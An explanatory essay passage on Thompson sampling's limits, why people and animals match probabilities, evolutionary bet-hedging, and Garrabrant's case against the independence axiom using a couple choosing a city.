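M is the reward the agent could expect if it learned which action was better before choosing. C measures its remaining uncertainty, as the covariance between the gap in reward and which action is better. For the messenger, M is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 and C is 0.96. The expression is smallest when x is 1.4 − 0.48 = 0.92, which is what the messenger expects to earn by going through the woods with 40% probability. Without the term Cx, the messenger would always take the road, which gives the highest available x, 1.

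One result supports the exact proportion. If we multiply C by any constant other than 1, some starting beliefs make the agent settle on one action forever while the other might still be better. Thompson sampling is the only rule in this family that avoids this for all starting beliefs.

But Qu and colleagues also found a more efficient rule outside the family, by minimising the sum of each round's squared expected regret. In a test with two actions, the rule had over 30% less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. By their formula, if p is the chance that the woods are safe, the messenger should go in with a probability of p/(1 − 2p), and should always go in if p is at least a third. If p is 25%, the messenger should go in half the time, which is twice the proportional rate.

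Thompson sampling can also explore too much. It keeps some chance of choosing each action until the best one is known with certainty. This is wasteful if one action both looks better and has been tested less, because taking that action then gives the most expected reward and the most information.

### When the learning is over

An agent using Thompson sampling spreads its choices only while it is unsure which action is best. If wheat A has succeeded in 6 years out of 10 and B in 4 out of 10, a farmer using Thompson sampling sows B about 20% of the time. If the results are 60 out of 100 and 40 out of 100, the figure falls to about 0.2%. A farmer who maximises the geometric mean of the harvest divides the hours 50, 30 and 20 every year, however long the records go back.

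With good records, Thompson sampling would lead to a corner solution. Suppose the farmer's weights for the three disasters come from centuries of data. The farmer then has only one hypothesis, which includes all three chances, and the best action under that hypothesis is to spend every hour on nets. The farmer would draw lots under Thompson sampling only by treating drought, flood and locusts as three separate hypotheses. The result depends on where the farmer draws the arithmetic-geometric boundary, as it did for work and video games.

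Exploration can continue indefinitely if the best action keeps changing. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) bounds the regret of Thompson sampling in such cases in terms of how unpredictable the changes are. But Russo and colleagues point out that if the changes are very fast, what the agent learns is out of date before it can use it, so it should explore less. They say a gambler who has time for fewer plays than there are levers should also explore less.

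The farmer preparing for a disaster has even less reason to explore. They will see which disaster comes whatever they prepare for, so they learn nothing about the chance of drought by digging wells. They might build some nets to find out how well nets work, but that knowledge would be useful only in later years. The main reason for using Thompson sampling therefore doesn't apply to a single season.

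Even where there is plenty to learn, dividing time between plans can prevent either from working. Ortega and Braun describe an agent that earns a reward only after taking the right action k times in a row, but doesn't know whether that action is A or B. Suppose k is 20. An agent that tries A 20 times and then, if necessary, B 20 times will get the reward within 40 steps. If the agent instead draws a new hypothesis at every step, it switches between A and B at random and will probably need around a million steps. It can avoid this by drawing a hypothesis and sticking with it for a while, as Goo and Hong's agent does, but then it is putting all its effort into one plan at a time.

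### The suitcase with a six-digit lock

Under Thompson sampling, the chance of choosing an action depends on how likely it is to be best, but not on how much better it is. If safe woods yielded 1.01 instead of 2, the messenger would still enter them with a probability of 40%. The first trip would reduce the expected payoff by about 0.6, which would take about 150 days to recover. Like the geometric mean of payoffs, Thompson sampling therefore gives little weight to unlikely hypotheses that predict huge rewards. Garrabrant considers this kind of protection the main benefit of plurality. The drawback is that the agent may also ignore real stakes.

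A reader of Garrabrant's work gave an example in which a suitcase has a six-digit lock, and in each turn you can guess the combination or pass. A right guess earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. Guessing has an expected reward of barely more than 1, so you should pass. But under each of the million hypotheses about the combination, the best action is to enter that combination, so Thompson sampling never passes and keeps guessing until it finds the right one.

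To isolate the reward from each turn, suppose that when you pass, you can still try a combination and see whether it was right, but you earn 9 either way. You then learn just as much by passing as by playing, but Thompson sampling still never passes.

Leike and colleagues had published a similar example. One lever always pays slightly less than 1, and one of n other levers pays exactly 1 while the rest pay nothing. An impatient expected-value maximiser always pulls the first lever and loses almost nothing. Thompson sampling tries about n/2 levers before finding the best one. Russo and colleagues describe a related failure, in which Thompson sampling never takes an action that would reveal the best action, because the revealing action is never itself the best. For example, if phoning the manufacturer for the combination took one turn and paid 9, Thompson sampling would keep guessing combinations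 instead.

The reader thought the problem came from choosing each hypothesis's best action before combining the hypotheses, not from the geometric mean. Plurality has the same problem, although it uses only arithmetic means. Treating the combination as chance within a single hypothesis fixes this, and the best action under that hypothesis is then to pass.

Garrabrant agreed that Thompson sampling combines two separate ideas: finding the best action under each hypothesis, and combining the hypotheses with a geometric mean. Plurality uses only the first, and Nash bargaining between the hypotheses uses only the second. He saw no reason an agent should have to apply both at the same level. If the million hypotheses bargained directly, with zero reward as the disagreement point, they would all agree to pass, because each would then get 9. But the result of bargaining this way generally depends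 on the choice of zero. Thompson sampling avoids that choice by replacing rewards with probabilities, which have a natural zero. Garrabrant also said that all he knew was that Thompson sampling had some good long-run guarantees.

This reply concedes that the method gives bad advice about the suitcase. Replacing rewards with probabilities removes the information that passing is nearly as good as a right guess. The long-run guarantees don't help much either. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) notes that the entropy in the regret bound can grow without limit as the number of actions grows. Here the entropy is about 20 bits, and each wrong guess reveals almost nothing, so the bound would allow an agent to guess wrongly for roughly the first 900,000 turns. If learning the combination required real guesses, you would need about half a million of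 them on average, and each wrong one would earn 8 units less than passing. Knowing the combination earns only one extra unit per turn, so you would have to play for about 4.5 million turns before you had earned more than by always passing.

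## Why do people and animals match probabilities?

Suppose a light repeatedly comes on at the left or right of a screen, and you guess which side will be next. It comes on at the left 70% of the time, whatever happened before, and you earn a small sum for each correct guess. Once you have noticed that left is more common, you can expect to earn the most by guessing left every time, which makes you correct 70% of the time. Many people instead guess left about 70% of the time and right about 30%. This is called probability matching, and psychologists have been trying to explain it since the 1950s.

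Someone who matches probabilities guesses left 70% of the time and is correct in 70% of those cases, which comes to 49% of all guesses. They guess the right-hand side the other 30% of the time and are correct in 30% of those cases, which adds 9%. They are therefore correct 58% of the time, 12 percentage points less than if they always guessed left. In general, if the likelier side has probability p, matching is correct p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is less than p unless p is 1/2 or 1.

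Matching looks like proportional allocation, but of guesses rather than the farmer's hours. Garrabrant thinks evolution inclined people towards techniques that maximise a geometric mean. Matching could be a sign of this, but Garrabrant admits to not having examined the data.

### How evolution could favour matching

Brennan and Lo argued in *The Origin of Behavior* (2011) that natural selection can produce matching even though individuals that match have fewer offspring on average. An example adapted from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) shows how. Birds can nest in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny years, which occur 70% of the time, each valley nest produces three chicks and the heat kills every chick on the plateau. In rainy years, the valley floods and each plateau nest produces three chicks. Each bird breeds once and then dies, and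 its chicks inherit its tendency to choose the valley.

A bird that nests in the valley has 2.1 chicks on average, compared with 0.9 on the plateau. But all the birds face the same weather, so a lineage that always nests in the valley dies out in the first rainy year. Its chance of lasting ten years is less than 3%.

Let f be the share of a lineage that nests in the valley. A sunny year multiplies the lineage's size by 3f, and a rainy year multiplies it by 3(1 − f). Over a long period about 70% of years are sunny, so the typical growth per year is

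(3f)^0.7 × (3(1 − f))^0.3

This is a weighted geometric mean, like the farmer's, with nests in place of hours. By the same proof, it is largest when f is 0.7, so the lineage that grows fastest divides its nests in proportion to the probabilities of the weather. The number of chicks per nest doesn't change this result, just as leverage didn't for the farmer.

| Share nesting in the valley | Growth in a sunny year | Growth in a rainy year | Typical growth per year | Average chicks per bird |
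|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70% | × 2.1 | × 0.9 | × 1.63 | 1.74 |
| 90% | × 2.7 | × 0.3 | × 1.40 | 1.98 |
| 100% | × 3 | × 0 | × 0 | 2.10 |

Brennan and Lo simulated five lineages of ten animals each, with a 75% chance of sun and a separate run of weather for each lineage. The lineage that always chose the valley had 13 sunny generations in a row, which has a probability of about 2%, and grew to nearly 16 million before rain killed them all. The lineage that chose the valley 75% of the time had about 31,000 members at that point, but after 25 generations it had 174 million. A lineage that chose the valley 90% of the time had 7 million.

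Whether the matching birds sacrifice themselves for the population, as people often say, depends on how we measure a bird's success. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, mention earlier work that measures it by the bird's share of the next generation. Suppose 70% of the birds nest in the valley. A valley nest has a 70% chance of producing chicks, but it then shares the next generation with many other valley nests. A plateau nest has only a 30% chance, but faces much less competition when it succeeds. The expected share is the same in both places. If 90% of the birds nested in the valley, a plateau nest would have nearly four times the expected share of a valley nest.

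### Shared and independent risk

Now suppose each bird has its own weather, perhaps because the birds live far apart. In a large lineage, 70% of the valley nests and 30% of the plateau nests succeed every year, so the lineage always grows by a factor of

3 × (0.7f + 0.3(1 − f))

The average number of offspring is largest when every bird nests in the valley. No single storm can kill them all, so the lineage gains nothing from having some birds on the plateau. Heller and Nehama state the general result that a population's long-run growth depends on the arithmetic mean of the number of offspring when risks are independent, and on the geometric mean when everyone shares the same risk. The distinction between independent and shared risks also mattered for the aid agency with a thousand farms.

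Many real risks are partly shared. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate the best mixture when everyone faces the same conditions in some generations and separate conditions in the rest. By their formula, 80% of the birds should nest in the valley if they share their weather in half of all years, and 95% should if they share it in a tenth of years. The lineages in that paper are copies of an AI agent, which people keep or discard according to how it behaves. A platform rule that applies to every copy is a shared risk, and the separate judgements of many users are independent risks.

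The best mixture also depends on how bad a wrong choice is. Suppose a nest in the right place produces two chicks and a nest in the wrong place still produces one. A sunny year then multiplies the lineage by 2f + (1 − f), or 1 + f, and a rainy year multiplies it by 2 − f. The logarithm of typical growth is

0.7 log(1 + f) + 0.3 log(2 − f)

As f increases, expected log growth changes at the rate 0.7/(1 + f) − 0.3/(2 − f). This rate is still positive when f is 1 (0.35 − 0.30), so the lineage should put every bird in the valley. Its typical growth is then 1.62 a year, compared with 1.57 for a lineage that matches. This is a corner solution even though all the birds share the same weather and growth depends on the geometric mean.

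With a 70% chance of sun, mixing is best only if a nest in the wrong place produces less than about 43% as many chicks as one in the right place. If it produces 30% as many, 87% of the birds should nest in the valley, and if it produces 10% as many, 74% should. Chicks that survive a wrong choice weaken the case for mixing, as the farmer's stored grain did. The birds should match the weather's probabilities exactly only if a wrong choice leaves no chicks and the whole lineage faces the same weather.

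### Bet-hedging in nature

Biologists call this kind of spreading "bet-hedging". They first proposed it to explain why some seeds of annual plants don't germinate when the others do. If every seed sprouted after the first rain, one drought could kill them all. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, which reviews the evidence, gives other possible examples, including bacteria that survive antibiotics and squirrels that hoard nuts in case the winter is long.

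It is hard to prove that any particular species is hedging. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* explains that variety within a population may come from genetic differences that suit individuals to different conditions, rather than from one set of genes that randomises. Even genetically identical organisms can differ because they specialise in different jobs, which is useful even in an environment that never changes.

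Hedging can also favour proportions that don't match the probabilities. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulated a population that switched between good and harsh conditions that lasted equally long on average. One type of organism bred quickly in good conditions and died quickly in harsh ones, while the other bred slowly and rarely died. The population grew fastest when about 80% of offspring were of the fast-breeding type, although good conditions held only half the time. It was least likely to die out when almost no offspring were of that type. In a population of at most 100, evolution led to a mixture between these two. Larger populations came closer to the mixture that maximised growth, and smaller ones evolved a safer mixture.

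A population can hedge even if no individual chooses at random. Heller and Nehama consider a choice between having one offspring for certain and taking a gamble. With equal probability, everyone who gambles has an average of either four offspring or a quarter of one. The population's typical growth factor is 1 if everyone gambles or nobody does, but 1.25 if half do. Half could gamble because everyone tosses a coin, or because some individuals are bolder than others and each always does what they prefer. Heller and Nehama show that a suitable range of attitudes to risk is enough for the fastest possible growth. So even if evolution favoured hedging by populations, it might have produced a mix of cautious and bold people instead of people who match probabilities.

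### Guessing film stars for money

Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, tested whether people's guesses change with payoffs in the way the evolutionary model predicts. Each of 82 people guessed 200 times whether a computer would show a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt. One of the two appeared 70% of the time, in random order. Seven people did badly in a simple control game, which suggested they weren't paying attention, so the analysis covered the other 75.

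Each person played one of four versions. Jolie was the more likely picture in two versions and Pitt in the other two. A correct guess always paid two virtual dollars, while a wrong guess paid nothing in one version of each pair and one dollar in the other. If payoffs were offspring and everyone shared the same risk, the model would predict that people choose the more likely picture 70% of the time when a wrong guess pays nothing and 100% of the time when it pays one dollar.

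People mixed their guesses more when a wrong guess paid nothing. Lo and colleagues excluded the first 50 guesses, when people were still learning, and allowed for the tendency of one person's guesses to resemble each other. They found a p-value of 0.022, meaning that if the payoffs made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would appear about 2% of the time. But neither group mixed its guesses to the degree the model predicted. The median participant made 129 correct guesses out of 200, which is what we would expect from someone who chose the more likely picture about 86% of the time.

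The direction of the effect is some evidence for the model. Larger rewards usually lead people to choose the likelier option more often, but here people mixed more in the versions where a wrong guess cost ten cents than in those where it cost five (each virtual dollar was worth five cents).

However, the risks in this game were independent, so even under the evolutionary model people should always have chosen the likelier picture. Lo and colleagues reply that evolution shaped people's preferences under shared risks, and that people can't always tell which kind of risk they face. For this to explain the results, people's instincts must respond to whether a wrong guess pays five cents but not to the fact that nobody else's outcome depends on the same picture.

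The participants' own accounts suggest that they may also have mixed their guesses because they were trying to beat the game. Although the order was random, 44% said they had found a pattern, and those people mixed their guesses more. One had worked out that Jolie appeared 70% of the time, but thought the program brought in Pitt when people chose her too often. The difference between the payoff versions was clear among people who said they had a strategy and absent among the 17 or so who said they didn't. That group is small, so the comparison is weak, but we would expect this result if people who earned nothing for a wrong guess tried harder to beat the game.

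### People and baboons

If matching were an ancient instinct, other primates should probably have it too. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave people and Guinea baboons nearly the same task. Both species chose between coloured shapes on a screen, one of which earned a reward 70% of the time. In the simplest version, one other shape earned the reward the remaining 30% of the time. In a harder version, two other shapes each earned it 15% of the time. The rewards were money for people and wheat pellets for baboons.

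After 480 trials, the people's last 60 choices were as follows.

| Number of shapes | Nearly always chose the best shape | Chose it more often than 70%, but not always | Matched or chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 13 of 39 | 8 of 39 | 18 of 39 |
| Three | 26 of 39 | 6 of 39 | 7 of 39 |

Only two of the seven people in the bottom right-hand cell were matching. The baboons did something like matching at first, but most soon settled on the best shape. Halfway through their 2,400 trials they were choosing it more than 95% of the time, and by the end all of them had stopped matching, whether they were choosing between two shapes or three. Saldana and colleagues concluded that matching among primates is restricted to humans doing the simplest tasks.

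The baboons chose well only when a mistake meant losing food. In another experiment, baboons could correct a wrong choice of shape and still get the pellet. Most then pressed the same part of the screen every time, whichever shape was there. People's choices were the same whether or not they could correct their mistakes, so money doesn't seem to be the main reason they choose as they do.

These results are hard to explain with the evolutionary model alone. Baboons' ancestors surely faced droughts that affected whole populations, just as ours did. When a wrong choice earns nothing, the model predicts that people will choose the best shape 70% of the time, whether there are two shapes or three. But most people stopped mixing when there were three. Saldana and colleagues add that young children seem to match less than adults, which is odd if adults inherited the habit.

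The evidence from other animals is mixed. Lo and colleagues cite reports of matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, while Saldana and colleagues cite studies in which monkeys and rats mostly chose the best option and cockroaches, fish and pigeons matched. Some of the disagreement may come from using one name for two things. Lo and colleagues equate probability matching with the matching law, which researchers first observed in pigeons. But *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* defines the matching law as a relation between an animal's choices and the rewards it actually collects, so an animal that makes 80% of its choices at one feeder should get 80% of its food there.

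In the game with the light, someone who matches probabilities makes 70% of their guesses on the left, but 84% of their correct guesses are there, which violates the matching law. Someone who always guesses left satisfies the law, because all their guesses, and so all their correct ones, are on the left. An experiment can therefore confirm the matching law without showing that animals match probabilities.

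Competition can also make animals spread out in proportion to food, even when there is no uncertainty about where the food is. Suppose one pond gets 70 pieces of bread a minute, another gets 30, and 100 ducks share the bread at their pond equally. If they all go to the better pond, each gets 0.7 pieces a minute, and a duck that left would get 30. Once 70 ducks are at the better pond and 30 are at the other, each gets one piece a minute and has no reason to move. *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (2026) traces this idea to a 1978 principle about foraging, and gives a case in which matching is an equilibrium for competing searchers. But your guesses about the light don't compete with each other, because guessing left doesn't make your next left guess less likely to be correct.

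### Four explanations of human matching

The best-known explanation is that people look for patterns. Real events rarely come in a completely random order, so someone who sees left, left, right, left may reasonably suspect a rule. Three shapes allow many more possible rules to remember and test, which could be why people in the baboon study gave up and chose the best shape. Saldana and colleagues favour this explanation. They cite studies in which people who matched did better than others when there was a real pattern, and studies in which people matched less after learning that the order was random.

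But a person looking for patterns would lose nothing by guessing left every time, because the light shows the right answer either way. The effect of pattern search may also be small. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults in a 70/30 task. They estimated that 85% of them were looking for patterns, usually ones involving just the last result or two, but that this affected performance by only 6%. The estimated effect was 19% for exploration, which means trying the less likely option in order to learn, and 13% for giving too much weight to recent results.

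People who rely on recent results can match probabilities without knowing them. Suppose you repeat your last guess if it was correct and switch if it was wrong. You will always guess the side where the light last appeared, so you will guess left 70% of the time. If you instead go with the majority of the last three lights, you will guess left 78% of the time. *Noisy Memory Generates Value in Changing Environments* reports that simulated agents with imperfect memories also tend to match. Habits like these are useful when conditions change, because old results may no longer be relevant. Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, mention the possibility that matching is a by-product of a way of learning that evolved because it works well in other situations. Evolution would then explain matching without lineages having to hedge.

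Neither recent results nor exploration can explain why people match when they make all their guesses at once. The most likely explanation in this case is a quick intuition. Someone guessing the results of ten spins of a wheel with seven green sections and three purple ones expects about seven greens, so they guess green seven times. *Banking on a Bad Bet* links matching to such expectations about a whole series of results. People in its experiments matched less when the ten guesses were about ten different games, such as a wheel and a die, where it is less natural to think about the total.

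Barlow, Doan and colleagues (2025) asked 907 Americans about such a wheel. In the first of three experiments, people who matched thought matching would give an average of 5.9 correct guesses out of ten and always guessing green would give 6.0. The true figures are 5.8 and 7. Only 31% of the people who matched ranked the strategies correctly (always guessing green, then matching, then an equal split), compared with 76% of those who always chose green. But ignorance doesn't fully explain matching, because in the third experiment most of the people who had matched and then ranked the strategies correctly matched again.

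Another recent study, *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025), gives some evidence against pattern search. It reports that people were equally likely to match whether or not they could watch the sequence of results and look for patterns in it. This conflicts with the studies that Saldana and colleagues cite, and the details of the task may matter a lot.

People probably match for several reasons. Quick intuition best explains matching on the wheel, and habits of learning explain it in long series of guesses with feedback. Inherited hedging could contribute in both cases. It correctly predicted the direction of the effect in the film-star game, which the other explanations would not obviously have done. But that is one result from 75 people, and the hedging model doesn't explain why baboons stop matching or why people match less when there are three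 options.

### Is matching a kind of caution?

Matching doesn't protect you from ending up with nothing, which is usually why people divide their effort between possible worlds. Over ten spins, your chance of getting three or fewer correct is about 1% if you always guess green, but nearly 6% if you guess green seven times and purple three times. Always guessing green also gives you a better chance of getting at least any given number correct.

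This means that always guessing green is best for anyone who prefers more money to less, however cautious they are. It also maximises the geometric mean of their wealth. The farmer's case is different because the farmer can divide the hours, whereas a single guess about the light can't be split between colours. The nearest alternative is to choose at random, like the farmer who drew lots.

The birds' lineage can divide its members between the plateau and the valley, so its situation is like the farmer's. Brennan and Lo give a real reason for matching to spread, but that reason applies to a lineage multiplying over many generations. A bird that simply wants to raise chicks this year should nest in the valley. Likewise, even if people inherited a habit of matching because it helped their ancestors' lineages grow, the habit could still be bad for some of their aims, such as winning as much money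 as possible in a guessing game.

A better test of whether people naturally favour proportional allocation would give them ten tokens to divide between green and purple before a single spin, and pay them $2 for each token on the right colour. Putting all ten on green would carry a 30% chance of getting nothing, while putting seven on green and three on purple would guarantee at least $6. People who chose that split might be maximising a geometric mean, or they might just be guessing seven greens out of ten from habit. Giving everyone $100 at the start would help to separate the two explanations. Someone who maximised the geometric mean of their total money would then put all ten tokens on green, while someone acting from habit would probably still put three on purple.

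## Is it irrational to prefer a mixture to each of its parts?

Putting seven tokens on green and three on purple guarantees a prize, while drawing lots to decide which colour gets all ten doesn't. Standard decision theory lets people prefer the division to putting all ten on either colour, but it doesn't let them prefer drawing lots to both of those options, because a lottery between two options can't be better than the better of the two. Garrabrant thinks a rational agent may sometimes prefer the lottery to both, so he rejects one of the axioms of expected utility theory.

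### Averaging over outcomes and averaging over parties

A Kelly bettor can accept expected utility theory in full, because they maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which is a utility function. With the coin that has a 60% chance of heads, they prefer a net stake of $20 on heads to staking all $100 on either side. But they wouldn't draw lots to choose between the two $100 stakes, since either could leave them with nothing. The same is true of the farmer who divides 100 hours among wells, banks and nets.

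Harwood objects to describing the geometric mean as just logarithmic utility, because two people could agree on the value of every outcome and one of them could still take the geometric mean of those values when the outcome is uncertain. But as long as no outcome has a value of zero, the person who takes the geometric mean chooses exactly like someone who maximises the expected logarithm of the value, and so obeys all the axioms.

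The geometric mean also has a problem with zero, because any chance of a zero outcome makes the whole mean zero. In one of Harwood's examples, a wizard offers a planet of a million people a gamble that doubles the population with probability p and otherwise wipes it out. Someone maximising the expected population should accept if p is above 50%, but someone maximising its geometric mean should refuse even if p is 99.9%. Refusing at every p below 100% violates the axiom of continuity, which requires some value of p at which the gamble is exactly as good as staying at a million. Harwood thinks it sensible to refuse at 51%, but finds it counterintuitive that a 1% chance of extinction gets the same score as a 99% chance. Overall, Harwood thinks the case for the arithmetic mean is good but not overwhelming.

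The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* presents Ole Peters's rule of maximising growth over time as a way of violating the axiom that Garrabrant rejects. A commenter replied that someone with logarithmic utility would make the same choices without violating the axiom. The post's author answered that Peters's rule changes with the gamble, and ignores risk when gains add up instead of compounding. A rule that changes like this might violate the axiom, but Kelly betting on a coin doesn't.

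Garrabrant's rule is different because it involves several parties. Each party calculates the expected utility of a lottery, and the agent takes the geometric mean of the results. With one party this is ordinary expected utility, but with two or more the agent can strictly prefer a lottery to every outcome in it.

### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Completeness says that they can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity says that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. The third axiom is continuity. The fourth is independence, which says that for any lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p below 1,

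A is at least as good as B if and only if pC + (1 − p)A is at least as good as pC + (1 − p)B

Here pC + (1 − p)A means getting C with probability p and otherwise getting A. The argument for the axiom is that if C happens, it makes no difference whether the alternative was A or B, and if C doesn't happen, the choice is between A and B, as before.

The axiom implies that no mixture is better than both its parts. Suppose B is at least as good as A, and let C be B. Then a mixture of B and A can't be better than a mixture of B and B, which is just B.

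Many people break the axiom in another way. In the Allais paradox, they prefer €1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of €1 million removed from both options, so independence requires them to choose the same way both times. *On The Independence Axiom* defends these people, on the grounds that a guaranteed million is worth protecting and a small chance of one isn't. In the comments, the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested that they may not be violating the axiom. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is more disappointing than getting nothing when that was likely anyway, so the two outcomes may not be the same.

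### The couple who might move to California

In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job offer in California next week, and if he gets it they will move there. He would love California, while Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They decide that if the offer doesn't come, they will move to Atlanta.

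Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the utilities in the first three rows of this table fit the story. If Alice and Bob have equal weight, the product of their expected utilities ranks the options in the same order as the geometric mean does.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.437 |
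| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.368 |
| 42% Atlanta, 58% Boston | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Boston is better than Atlanta on its own, but Atlanta is the better fallback when California is likely. This violates independence. It happens because the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities responds to percentage changes in each. When California is likely, Bob's expected utility is high with either fallback, so choosing Atlanta over Boston lowers it by only 9% and raises Alice's by 30%. When there is no chance of California, choosing Atlanta lowers Bob's utility by two thirds.

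The last row is a mixture that beats both its parts. If the couple moves to Atlanta with probability p and otherwise to Boston, Alice's expected utility is 0.4 + 0.6p and Bob's is 0.6 − 0.4p. The product is

0.24 + 0.2p − 0.24p²

which is largest when p is about 42%. So with no chance of California, the couple would rather draw lots than choose either city.

Both results depend on averaging before multiplying. If the couple instead multiplied their utilities in each city and then averaged these products over the chances, Boston would be the better fallback, at 0.368 against 0.36, and no lottery could beat the better city. This is also a kind of fairness, but it applies to how things turn out rather than to what people could expect. One of Garrabrant's readers thought it more natural to do more for whichever of the two had worse luck. If the offer doesn't come, Bob has had the worse luck,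 so on this view the couple should move to Boston.

### The Dutch book

The usual objection to violating independence is that someone could exploit the couple with a Dutch book, a set of trades that each look good to them but together lose them money. Suppose a bookmaker lets the couple choose a fallback for free, and they choose Atlanta. The offer doesn't come. The bookmaker now lets them switch to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities from scratch, Boston wins by 0.24 to 0.20, so they pay a penny for a plan they could have had for free a week earlier.

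Foreseeing this doesn't help much. If the couple knew they would switch, they would realise that their plan to move to Atlanta was really a plan to move to Boston, which is worth only 0.368. Each of them would then give up as much as 0.05 of their utility in advance to have someone hold them to Atlanta. They would lose that amount even if the offer came, although they could have had the same plan without any loss by sticking to it. Thornley points out more generally that people who plan around their own future changes of mind can end up giving something up to secure what they could have kept anyway.

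Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't accept the bookmaker's offer. They are updateless, so after learning that there is no job in California, they still take into account the worlds in which there is one. Bob is doing very well in those worlds, so he can do less well in this one. So the couple never wants to switch to Boston, and the bookmaker makes no money.

Doubts about independence and interest in updatelessness have been linked from the start. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Dai questioned whether the axiom makes sense for people who are uncertain which of several observers they are, and later said that updateless decision theory came partly out of that question. Demski's Geometric UDT, by contrast, is supposed to choose policies that maximise expected utility under some prior.

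### Is it a preference or a commitment?

Garrabrant's reply works as a defence against the bookmaker, but it requires giving up consequentialism, which in this context means choosing by looking only at what can still happen. *On The Independence Axiom* explains why, using a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that people making a series of choices must obey independence if they satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan you made. The couple violates independence but carries out its plan, so it must give up consequentialism. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this approach resolute choice.

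In the world where the offer doesn't come, Bob gets 0.2 in Atlanta instead of 0.6 in Boston, to balance the good fortune he would have had in a world that isn't actual. He makes the same kind of sacrifice as someone who hands Omega $100 after the coin has landed tails.

Thornley, drawing on work by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, objected that resolute people must either act against their own preferences when the time comes or change those preferences. Acting against them seems irrational, and changing them does not defend the original preferences. The post's author replied that there may be a third possibility. Someone who cares about the whole plan has the same preference all along, and carrying on satisfies it.

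Garrabrant sees the couple this way. He says they are happy to move to Atlanta, and he extends the example to a second couple, who had accepted the job in California and never discussed a fallback before the money disappeared overnight. He thinks they might still choose Atlanta, because they would have chosen it if they had considered the possibility in advance. The second couple has no agreement to honour, so if they choose Atlanta, they must prefer it.

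It is harder to say this of Bob. A reader pointed out that Bob still wants to live in Boston, and that the agreement only means moving there would now cause a quarrel with Alice. Garrabrant answered that he was describing what the couple prefers, not what Bob prefers. So the couple may prefer Atlanta while Bob is only committed to it. How well the defence works then depends on whether a couple can have preferences of its own, and Harsanyi's theorem is the main reason to doubt that it can have these particular ones.

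### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose the group's own preferences also satisfy them, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group must then be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. (If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, the weights needn't be negative.)

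If the group is indifferent whenever its members are, its utility for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities, a for Alice and b for Bob. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives Alice and Bob each the average of their own two expected utilities, and by the axioms it must also give the group the average of its two utilities. Only a weighted sum of a and b, plus a constant, always averages this way. The product a × b is curved, which is why a mixture can beat both its parts.

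No weighted sum matches the couple's preferences. Let Alice's weight be w and Bob's be 1 − w. Atlanta then scores 0.2 + 0.8w and Boston scores 0.6 − 0.2w, so the couple prefers Boston only if w is below 0.4. But a chance of California adds the same amount to both plans, so they prefer Atlanta as the fallback only if w is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, the two cities and every lottery between them are equally good, so an advantage as small as a free parking space could decide the choice.

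Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group obeys independence, which is the point in dispute, so one reader was too quick to cite it as proof that only a weighted sum should count as a group's preferences and that everything else is a procedure for making decisions. The theorem does show that a group that obeys all the axioms and takes account only of its members' utilities can't also care about how evenly it shares out their prospects.

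### Paying Alice, or describing the outcomes differently

The same reader argued that the couple had overlooked a better deal. Bob could promise to compensate Alice for moving to Boston if the California job fell through, and both might be better off than under their plan. Garrabrant agrees that if Alice and Bob can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise their total utility at that rate and make the transfers afterwards. At a one-to-one rate, the utilities in the table total 1.2 in Atlanta and 1.0 in Boston, so the couple should choose Atlanta over Boston whether or not there is any chance of California. Alice could then compensate Bob, and they would no longer violate the axiom. Garrabrant chose a big decision so that compensation would be difficult. But many couples could manage some compensation, and the more they can manage, the less reason they have to violate the axiom.

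Another reader suggested including the job offer when describing the outcomes. "Atlanta after Bob missed out on California" and "Atlanta when California was never possible" would then be different outcomes, and the couple could give them different utilities. On this view, agents care about events, and we don't need to mix up their preferences with probabilities.

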